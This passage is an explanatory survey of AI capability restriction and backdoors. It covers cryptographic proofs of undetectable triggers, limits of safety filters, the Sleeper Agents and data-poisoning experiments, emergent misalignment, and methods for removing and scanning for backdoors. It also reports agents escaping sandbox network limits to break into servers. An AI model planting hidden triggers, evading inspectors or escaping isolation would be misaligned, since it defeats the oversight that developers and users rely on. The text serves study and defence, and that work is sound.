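Ordinary security practices still apply to learned models, because a model runs on computers, depends on other people's code and is handled by many people before it reaches a user. Vassilev and colleagues recommend established supply-chain precautions, such as checking downloaded training data against a published fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. Operators of hosted models can verify customers' identities, limit how many requests they make and keep logs. David C suggests also logging failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries before an injection works.

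These measures matter most for agents, models that can act through tools such as a web browser or an email account. Rescorla advises designing an agent as though the model were completely malicious, so that the damage it can do depends on its permissions. David C likewise prefers fixed rules outside the model to trying to block malicious text. One rule he cites is that a model reading an outsider's material should have only that outsider's privileges. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email would have no access to the company's payment system.

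Layering several defences also helps, but less so if they are similar. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a classifier built from a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000 only if their failures were unrelated.

Ordinary security controls limit a model's actions but not the text it writes. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software, might stop a coding agent from attacking a server, but it won't stop a user from copying an exploit the agent wrote and running it elsewhere. These controls therefore protect the operator from a misbehaving model better than they protect the public from a malicious user.

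Isolation can also fail. Heldt and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards used previously unknown flaws to get around network restrictions and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A sandbox is itself software, which these agents were good at breaking. Discussing recent unsanctioned actions by AI models, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told UKTN (2026) that detection after an incident would not be enough, but he still called established security fundamentals essential.

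### Where the encryption analogy holds

Cases of weakened encryption are a good guide to only a minority of model restrictions. These are restrictions that stay in use, that outsiders can exploit, and that leave the product's legitimate users worse off.

Published weights easily meet the first condition, and the second is easier to meet than expected because models receive instructions and data through the same channel. An attacker who planted text in someone else's session to trigger Fable 5's switch to a weaker model would be downgrading the victim, much as a Logjam attacker did. The result would usually be less serious, because a weaker model only does worse work, whereas breaking a 512-bit key exchange exposed the whole connection. The attacker would benefit only if the better model would have caught something that the weaker one missed, such as malware in a file.

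A secret password lock is the closest match to Dual EC, but it is worse in that researchers have no reliable way to find a hidden password in a model's weights.

Most restrictions still do not meet the third condition. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the customer, and the likely victims are people outside the conversation. Prompt injection through outside material is closer to the encryption cases, because the victim is often the model's user, as Vassilev and colleagues note.

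A restriction can also hurt a defender without any attacker exploiting it. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, argues in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that this happened to Hugging Face during the July attack. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models blocked its attempts to analyse the intrusion, so it turned to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The restriction presumably hindered Hugging Face, but Schneier doesn't show that switching models made the damage worse.

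He concludes more broadly that nobody can enable defence without also enabling attack. That seems too strong given Heldt and colleagues' results, in which some models differed much less in repair than in attack. He also claims that open models can't have guardrails, but they can be trained to refuse requests, even if that training is easy to remove.

Schneier's account suggests another parallel with the export rules, which allowed strong encryption at home but only weak encryption abroad. Some American companies have special access to the restricted cyber abilities, and he suspects that Hugging Face was left out because of its French origins. If the developer granted such access by account, it would at least avoid the technical mistake behind Logjam, because an outsider could not make a vetted customer's system use the weaker version. Defenders without access would still have to use the weaker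 version or find an alternative.

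## Mathematical results on hidden triggers and filters

Researchers have no reliable way to find a hidden password in a model's weights. For some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that better tools won't change this unless they also break widely trusted cryptography. Other proofs concern defenders who neutralise a trigger without finding it, and filters that are much weaker than the model they guard.

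*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company may have kept a secret key that lets it adjust any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants. Similarly, a buyer who sees a restricted model refuse every request for an exploit would want to know that no secret key turns the refusals off.

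### What undetectable means

In the paper's definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains the model and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to alter an input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if nobody can efficiently tell models trained this way from honestly trained ones.

Suppose a tester examines a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Let *a* be the probability of a 1 when the model has the backdoor and *b* the probability of a 1 when it doesn't. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference between *a* and *b* is negligible for every tester that runs in polynomial time. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a security parameter that works much like the length of a key. Negligible means the difference shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and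 so on. Tossing a coin gives a difference of zero, so no practical test for an undetectable backdoor does noticeably better than guessing.

Whether a tester can detect a hidden trigger depends on what the tester can see. A black-box tester can only send the model inputs and read its answers, like a customer of a closed model. A white-box tester has the complete description of the model, including every weight, like someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, a white-box tester can run every check a black-box tester can and also inspect the model's internals and training data.

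### A trigger that needs a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple checksum, a calculation on the input that a random input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If an input passes, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer instead of its normal one. Someone who knows the checksum's secret can make any input pass by changing at most *n* + 1 of its entries. However, anyone who reads the network or collects enough triggered inputs can work out the secret.

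Digital signatures solve this problem for the attacker. The owner uses a secret signing key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone can check it with the matching public verification key. Software companies sign their updates so that a computer can confirm where an update came from without being able to forge a signature.

The malicious trainer adds a verification key and a signature-checking routine to the model. The model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that the message specifies. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original model.

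The clean and backdoored models give the same answer to every input without a valid signature, so anyone who finds an input on which they differ without having the signing key has forged a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, there is no fast way to forge signatures and therefore no fast way to find such inputs. Secure schemes exist as long as one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography already depends on that assumption.

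This argument still holds when the tester has the weights, because they contain only the verification key. It also holds when the tester has seen many triggered inputs, since old signatures don't help anyone sign a new message. But an inspector may well be able to tell from the weights that the model contains a checking routine, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide in the basic version. The inspector could then reject the model without learning how to trigger it. So the signature construction is undetectable only to a black-box tester.

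A signature-based trigger works for any classifier whose inputs are long enough to hold a signature. The buyer can't count on fine-tuning to remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rebuild any neural network, at similar size and with one extra layer, so that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, leaves it unchanged. However, a buyer who fine-tuned a model and saw no change would have good reason to be suspicious.

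*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the signature method to image classifiers and proposes some legitimate uses for it. In one, users without the secret key get only "garbage" outputs. This is a password lock backed by a proof, and its key would be much harder to guess than a word in a prompt. However, the paper's applications strictly require that users have only black-box access to the model. A cryptographic lock therefore suits a closed model, whose developer could just as well check passwords outside the model.

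### Why random tests miss it

Suppose a company buys a safety classifier in which the trainer has hidden a signature check. For simplicity, let the signature be only 20 bits long, with exactly one valid signature for each message. A random test has a valid signature with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The chance of at least one valid signature in a million random tests is 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%, by the same formula as for repeated jailbreak attempts.

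The tester would probably hit the trigger but might not notice. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of ordinary requests, it will also make about 10,000 mistakes in the million tests, and the triggered answer will look like one of them.

A person with the signing key needs only one attempt to submit a valid 128-bit signature. A tester without the key who ran a billion tests a second for a century would complete about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ tests, and the chance that any had a valid signature would be about one in 10²⁰. The tester can't learn from failed attempts, because the classifier gives its normal answer to a signature with 127 correct bits, just as it does to a random one. Testing with realistic requests wouldn't help either, since ordinary users don't write valid signatures by accident.

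The attacker needs somewhere to put the signature, and in ordinary text, small choices of spelling and spacing can encode it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax return altered to fool a model only by writing the taxpayer's street address differently.

### When the inspector has the weights

The white-box result in the 2022 paper covers two simple kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves alone, so that training only decides how to combine that layer's outputs. In one of them, known as random Fourier features, the model's yes-or-no answer for an input *x* is the sign of

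Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)),

where the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random and the *w*ᵢ are learned.

The malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but replaces the random numbers it uses with others that look random and share a hidden direction. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every cosine in the model's sum, which flips the sign of the sum and therefore the answer.

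An inspector would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to notice the pattern in the weights. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use those lattice problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The other kind of network replaces the cosine with a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The proof for this network assumes that a different problem, sparse PCA, is hard.

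An attacker can plant the backdoor just by replacing random-looking values, as with Dual EC, which Goldwasser and colleagues cite as a precedent. But their white-box trigger is easier for others to exploit, because the attacker adds the same key to every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use the backdoor too.

These networks are also far from a modern language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why the proof doesn't simply carry over. First, the proof has a clear standard for a clean model because the weights of an untampered random layer come from a known distribution, but there is no such standard for trained weights. Second, a modern network has many layers, and a change planted in one has to survive the calculations in the others.

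Kalavasis and colleagues later extended white-box undetectability to arbitrary neural networks and language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled copy came from. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, such obfuscation remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another way to build a backdoor for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Nobody can efficiently find its trigger, even with the weights, but it doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability, so an inspector might still detect that the model has a backdoor.

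Both of these 2026 papers try to extend the white-box guarantee to pretrained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger guarantee, which holds even if the inspector has unlimited computing power. The research is moving towards realistic networks, but the proof that covers language models still depends on a tool that nobody can use on models that large.

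### Defending without finding the trigger

A defender may be able to disarm a trigger without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes and the correct answer doesn't vary sharply between similar inputs. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a trigger with larger changes. The defender can increase the noise in response, but too much makes the model's ordinary answers less accurate.

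Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues take a different approach, which they compare to washing your hands. You can't see germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none. They start from an old trick for correcting programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. You want 37 + 45 but suspect that the program gets this sum wrong. You can pick a random number, say 61, and use the program to compute 37 + 61, which is 98, and 45 − 61, which is 84 modulo 100. You then use it to add 98 and 84, which gives 82, the right answer.

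The program never receives the suspect sum. Each of the three questions has at most a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so the whole calculation fails at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

A similar method works for a model if the correct answers roughly follow a linear function. The defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the suspect input, queries the model at both, and extends the line through the results to estimate the answer for the suspect input. Each point on its own is uniformly random, so an attacker can't have corrupted many of the points the defender will pick without visibly ruining the model's accuracy. The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median estimate. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number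 of input dimensions, whereas training a new model would need more examples for larger inputs. However, in the basic version, errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. For polynomials, they grow much faster as the degree rises.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a defender examines each input as it arrives and decides whether it is a trigger. The attacker first chooses a model and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker alters the model so that its answer changes on the trigger, while its answers change on at most a fraction *ε* of all inputs. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and must say which.

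With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*V*, where *V* is the VC dimension of the class of models in the game. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of inputs to which its models can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. The defender trains new models on small random samples of the suspect model's answers. These samples are unlikely to include altered answers, so the defender uses the new models' majority vote to estimate what the original model would have answered, and flags the input if the suspect model's answer differs.

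When computing time is realistically limited, whether a defence exists depends on the class of models. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that can be learned efficiently from examples. For decision trees, which answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, they give a defence that takes about as long as running the tree once. It flags inputs that need an unusually long series of questions, because a rare exception has to be deep in the tree. But no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include practical neural networks, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

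| Defence | What the defender has | Who picks the trigger | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over noise (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) | Queries to the model | The attacker, within a limited distance of the original input | Correct answers change smoothly, and the noise exceeds the attacker's changes |
| Removal without detection (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues) | Queries to the model and, in some versions, correctly labelled examples | The attacker | Correct answers are close to a linear, polynomial or "Fourier-heavy" function (shallow decision trees are one example); inputs are uniformly distributed; the model is accurate on average |
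| Detection as inputs arrive (Christiano and colleagues) | The full description of the model and random examples of its answers | Chance | The backdoor changes very few answers, and the class of models allows an efficient defence |

The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but the other conditions are much harder to meet for a chatbot. Nobody knows a simple function that gives the correct response to every request, and people's requests are very different from uniformly random strings. A request to write an exploit doesn't split into random-looking pieces whose answers add up to the exploit. Removal without detection is therefore possible in principle, but it is still far from a practical tool for cleaning language models.

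The negative result about circuits has limits too. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their obfuscated construction, although a trained model could be hard to interpret in a looser sense. They also note that a defender who had the key the attacker used to build the model could easily spot the trigger. Records of how a developer made a model might therefore allow a defence that the finished weights alone would not.

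### Filters weaker than the model

Developers keep safety classifiers small partly because a classifier as large as the model would make every answer much more expensive. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask whether such a small filter can always be made to work. Their filter screens prompts before they reach the model. Its developers can query the model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights and must run significantly faster than the model.

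They prove that for some models, no filter of this kind can work. An attacker can easily write harmful prompts that the model will follow but the filter can't distinguish from harmless ones, so the filter could stop them only by blocking harmless prompts as well. The proof assumes that harmless prompts are varied and that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that take a chosen, much longer time to solve. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, a weaker assumption is enough, and the result covers any filter that runs in polynomial time.

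This means that no amount of training can guarantee that a small filter in front of a large model will recognise everything the model can. The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues reply that the developer would then have to explain why anyone should trust the filter, and why not use it in place of the model. A developer could train the filter only to recognise harm, which might make it easier to test than a general assistant, and could accept the extra cost for the most dangerous subjects. A developer who owns the model can also let the filter read the model's internal states, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

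A second theorem concerns filters applied to the model's answers. For any language model, there is another model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, for which no efficient filter can identify the harmful answers, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The result matters only when harm is hard to judge from the answer, as with a business plan that subtly recommends turning away certain clients. It is less worrying for exploits, because a tester can run the code in a sandbox and see what it does.

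Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. This conclusion goes further than their theorems, which show that some models defeat such filters but not that any commercial model does. They concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but point out that attackers have exploited theoretical weaknesses before. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. This is a reason not to dismiss the result, but we can't tell from one case how often theoretical weaknesses lead to real attacks.

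In any event, a harmful prompt that gets past a filter is only a failed restriction.

### What an inspector can certify

Testing a model on randomly drawn requests can put an upper bound on how often it fails on requests of that kind. Suppose a model refuses all of 10,000 exploit requests drawn at random from those that real users send. A tester can then say with 95% confidence that it complies with fewer than about three in 10,000 such requests. This bound is useful for a restriction meant to stop casual misuse, but it doesn't apply to someone who holds a secret key, because that person's requests aren't drawn at random from the same pool.

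An inspector also cannot fully certify that small changes to a prompt never alter the model's decision. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor, an inspector cannot distinguish a model that resists all such changes from one whose decision they can alter on every input. This limit applies to future as well as present methods of training robust models, but only for the types of inspector access and networks that the proofs cover.

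Verifying a leading model's training, instead of the finished model, is still too expensive. The inspector would also have to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from, since the white-box attacker needs to change only these. Verification best suits a customer who only rents computing power. A company that sells a restricted model has normally chosen the data and training method itself, so an inspector has no agreed data and method to check the training against.

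All of these are worst-case results, and the backdoor theorems assume a trainer who wants to deceive the model's users. An honest developer who trains a model to refuse exploit requests doesn't build in a signature check, and the proofs give no reason to think that refusal training would create one by accident. The theorems are therefore relevant to whether a buyer or government inspector can certify a restricted model, but they aren't evidence that an honest restriction introduces a vulnerability.

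The company that sells the model could plant a trigger, but so could an employee, a contractor or an intruder who controls the training run. The intruder at Juniper similarly changed a constant in another party's product. Any of them could also plant a trigger in an unrestricted model. But as with tampered unlearning, the restriction makes a trigger that restores the missing skill more valuable to whoever holds it.

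## Experiments with backdoors and password locks

People can plant a hidden trigger in a language model with ordinary fine-tuning, without using a digital signature. The training examples need to show one kind of behaviour when the trigger is in the prompt and another when it isn't. Researchers have used this method to build backdoors, whose trigger causes harmful behaviour, and password locks, whose password restores a skill. There is no proof that these triggers can't be found, so researchers need experiments to learn how easily people can plant, remove or detect them.

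### The shared recipe

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as a rule with two branches. If *x* is the prompt and *y* the answer, the model's probability of giving that answer is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *q*(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains the trigger, and *r*(*y* | *x*) otherwise.

In a backdoored model, *r* is normal, helpful behaviour and *q* is whatever the attacker wants. A password lock has the same form, but *r* is the imitation of a weaker model and *q* is giving good answers.

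A tester therefore sees good behaviour from a backdoored model and has to consider what else it might do, but sees poor work from a locked model and has to consider whether it can do better. The two also differ in the comparison test, because a clean model would never have written the backdoor's malicious answers, whereas a password only gives its holder what the unlocked model would have given everyone.

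### Sleeper Agents

In the best-known backdoor experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere built two kinds of backdoor. In one, a short tag in the prompt made the model answer every request with the same hostile sentence. In the other, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year as the date and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the next. A date is a worrying trigger because a company could test the model thoroughly this year and see nothing wrong, then have the backdoor activate next year.

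Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models standard safety training. They used fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones), and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to repeat it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these methods removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

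The two-branch rule suggests why. The models already behaved well without the trigger, so most of the safety training had nothing to correct. It could improve *r* slightly without changing *q*.

But the backdoors' persistence also depended on how they were made. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, rebuilt both backdoors and found that, to make them last, the attacker also had to train the model so that its internal pattern for triggered misbehaviour was unrelated to its pattern for ordinary misbehaviour. Without that step, normal safety training could undo the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that a careful attacker can make a lasting trigger, but much weaker evidence that any learned conditional behaviour will last by default.

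### How much poisoned data it takes

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training. An outsider would have to slip poisoned examples into data that someone else collects, often from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents that would take.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and sensible text otherwise.

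The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-weight models. Earlier research had assumed that attackers needed a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a model of that size would be about 600 times as much text as Souly and colleagues used. The attack is therefore much more practical against large models than people had thought.

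The researchers found the same pattern in an experiment closer to capability restriction. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests, but added examples in which a trigger followed the request and the model complied. The success of the attack depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar-looking string. The researchers got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

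The resulting model has been trained to refuse, but anyone who knows the secret trigger can turn its refusals off. Companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate one of them, though nobody has studied closely how practical this would be. A company relying on the refusals would probably not notice the backdoor, because the model would pass the company's own tests.

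The 250-document result doesn't show how many documents an attacker would need to compromise a commercial chatbot. Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the fine-tuning and safety training that follow. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. They don't claim to know why some backdoors last longer than others.

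### Triggers that nobody planted

The triggers in these experiments were deliberate, but research on emergent misalignment shows that a trigger can also appear as a side effect of training. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice.

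Betley and colleagues also trained a backdoored variant on examples that contained insecure code only when a trigger was present. This model showed the broader bad behaviour only when the trigger was present. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that Chua and colleagues later studied the effect in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It also notes that a misaligned model may still refuse direct harmful requests, so a developer who only tests refusals could miss the problem.

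Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three proposed remedies in *Conditional misalignment*. All three reduced or eliminated the bad behaviour in standard tests, but the behaviour could still appear in response to a trigger that nobody had chosen.

Diluting the bad examples with good ones is one remedy, but it can leave misalignment that standard tests largely miss. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions on other subjects. When the questions were reworded to mention the sea, fishing or seafood, it gave misaligned answers to three of them between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time. The researchers also trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary conversations. With 20% insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in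 the standard test, but reached 22.3% and 31.2% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code.

Another approach is to repair the model afterwards with good examples, which mostly worked. After GPT-4o had trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, even with the code formatting. That was still about ten times the rate in the standard test, but the multiple matters less when both rates are so low.

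The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behaviour seem expected, so that the model doesn't learn it as normal. Anthropic has used it in training its own models. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on data that led GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's persona when a question asked for answers in a distinctive format. The model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers without inoculation, while most inoculated versions did so in at most 1%. But when they put the inoculation instruction back into the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%, and in some versions an instruction with the opposite meaning also triggered the persona. A differently worded inoculation left a much narrower trigger.

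Diluting the data and repairing the model are cases of failed restriction. A model trained only on insecure code misbehaves in many kinds of conversation, and these measures removed most but not all of that misbehavior. Inoculation looks more like an added weakness, because the treated model did worse with one particular instruction than the untreated model did without it. That comparison is imperfect, since the untreated model's 31% rate comes from tests with no such instruction. When Dubiński and colleagues gave the untreated model various instructions, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

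### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

A developer who suspects a backdoor may not need to find its trigger. Easley and Farquhar's method, LIRA, requires only a good guess about the harm. If the developer fears insecure code, for example, they plant their own backdoor that produces insecure code in response to a known trigger. They then train the model to answer an instruction containing that trigger as it would answer the instruction without it.

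Ordinary safety training could do that too, but Easley and Farquhar suspect it mostly changes what the model does after it has processed the instruction as harmful. LIRA blocks the training updates that come directly from the model's response, so training changes only how the model processes the instruction. The later layers then receive much the same internal pattern with or without the trigger.

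A stronger version of the defence first trains the middle third of the model's layers to remove the difference between triggered and ordinary instructions. It then trains the first third to find new internal patterns that bring the bad behaviour back, and retrains the middle third to remove those patterns. After enough rounds, the defence should also work against the pattern produced by the attacker's unknown trigger.

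On Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, the basic method cut the hostile-sentence backdoor by 99.3% in a single training step. Circuit breakers, an older defence that pushes a model's internal states for harmful requests away from their original form, cut it by 43.1%. The insecure-code backdoor was much harder to remove. The basic method reduced insecure code by only 4.9%, while the adversarial version reduced it by 73.0%, to the level of a model with no backdoor. The adversarial version also worked for JavaScript, which was not in the defender's training examples. The result on Llama 3.1 8B was similar.

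Easley and Farquhar also found that automatic scores can be misleading. Circuit breakers seemed to have disrupted the hostile-sentence backdoor, but when they read the answers themselves, they saw that the model sometimes expressed the same hostility in other words.

Easley and Farquhar also tested LIRA for unlearning. Gemma's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about offensive cybersecurity fell by about 21 points, while its score on a general knowledge exam barely changed. An older unlearning method lowered accuracy slightly more, by 24 points, but sometimes made the model produce nonsense. LIRA may only prevent the model from expressing the knowledge, and Easley and Farquhar don't claim that it removes it. An attacker who can fine-tune the model could still bring the knowledge back.

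*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a related method, targeted latent adversarial training, has also improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. So the failure of safety training in *Sleeper Agents* doesn't extend to every kind of training. The defender still has to guess the harmful behaviour, but this may be easy for a restricted model. A defender worried about a trigger that turns off refusals already knows what the model would do without them. This defence would miss a trigger for behaviour nobody has thought of.

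### Searching for triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a backdoor scanner for defenders who have a model's weights but don't know the trigger or the harm it causes. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor more closely than the rest of their fine-tuning data.

The scanner first gets the model to produce text from almost no prompt, under 510 different settings, and looks for fragments that recur. It then places each candidate fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the answers much less varied and very different from the usual ones. It also affects attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the text influences the processing of the others. In backdoored models, the parts of the trigger attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt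 hardly attends to the trigger. The scanner ranks the fragments by these signs.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues deleted parts of a five-token trigger and found that the backdoor often still worked. In the smallest model they tested, with 270 million weights, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models responded less readily to partial triggers, with no clear pattern by size. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, however, similar-looking strings mostly failed to activate the backdoors.

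Strings that look nothing like the trigger can also activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a search that found mostly garbled strings with little or no relation in meaning to the planted triggers. On 712 harmful questions, their average success rate was less than 5% below that of the original triggers, and for some models it was higher. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a private off switch into a restricted model, because someone who has never seen a trigger planted by fine-tuning may still be able to activate the backdoor. In the signature-based designs that cryptographers have proved secure, only the key holder can use it.

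Several other detection methods use different evidence. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and compares the change with those in clean models. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors a model during use by tracking how often it rejects a smaller model's drafts. Many services speed up a large model by having a smaller one draft the next few words, which the large model accepts or rejects. A trigger makes the large model produce text the small one didn't predict, so the large model rejects more drafts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) doesn't need access to the weights. It repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts to see whether it eventually produces its own trigger.

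| Method | What the defender needs | Backdoors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The weights | 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful answer; most of six models that wrote insecure code | None in 13 clean models |
| Comparing weight changes (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*) | The weights before and after fine-tuning, and clean models to compare | All those in the paper | 2 of 6 clean models in one test, none after a correction |
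| Rejected drafts (*SpecGuard*) | A trustworthy smaller model running alongside | All but 0.0–0.3% of triggered requests in the main experiments | Mainly on requests with short answers |
| Feeding answers back (*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops*) | Only the model's answers | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 2 in 1,185 rounds with clean models |

The scanner's figures come from *Compositional Threat Analysis*. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* also reports that the scanner outperformed two earlier tools, one of which works only if the harmful behaviour is known in advance.

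These are good results, but few clean models were tested. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13 clean models. The false-alarm rate matters a lot for a public collection of models, where backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would catch about nine backdoored models and flag about 100 clean ones.

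False alarms can also depend on the clean models' training. The weight comparison initially flagged two models with no backdoor because their fine-tuning had used smaller steps than the reference models' had. The correction fixed this, but the threshold for one model family is still based on a single clean example.

Repeating the feedback test makes it more likely to reveal a backdoor, but also more likely to raise a false alarm on a clean model. If rounds were independent, the chances over 100 rounds would be about 89% and 16%, respectively. The real figures would vary by model, since both observed false alarms came from Llama 3.2, when ordinary text happened to use words close to the trigger.

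These methods work best when the trigger is a fixed piece of text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works better with fixed answers than with varied ones such as insecure code, and that it may miss some kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looked for memorised text in samples from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 samples was related to the franchise. The test used a single setting and did not run the whole scanner, but it suggests that triggers defined by meaning leave fewer traces in a model's output.

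Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier task, in which the defender already knows the harmful behaviour and only has to find what triggers it. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. Triggers that arise by accident from training on fish recipes or insecure code also depend on subject or style, so the scanners are probably worst at finding the kind an honest developer is most likely to create.

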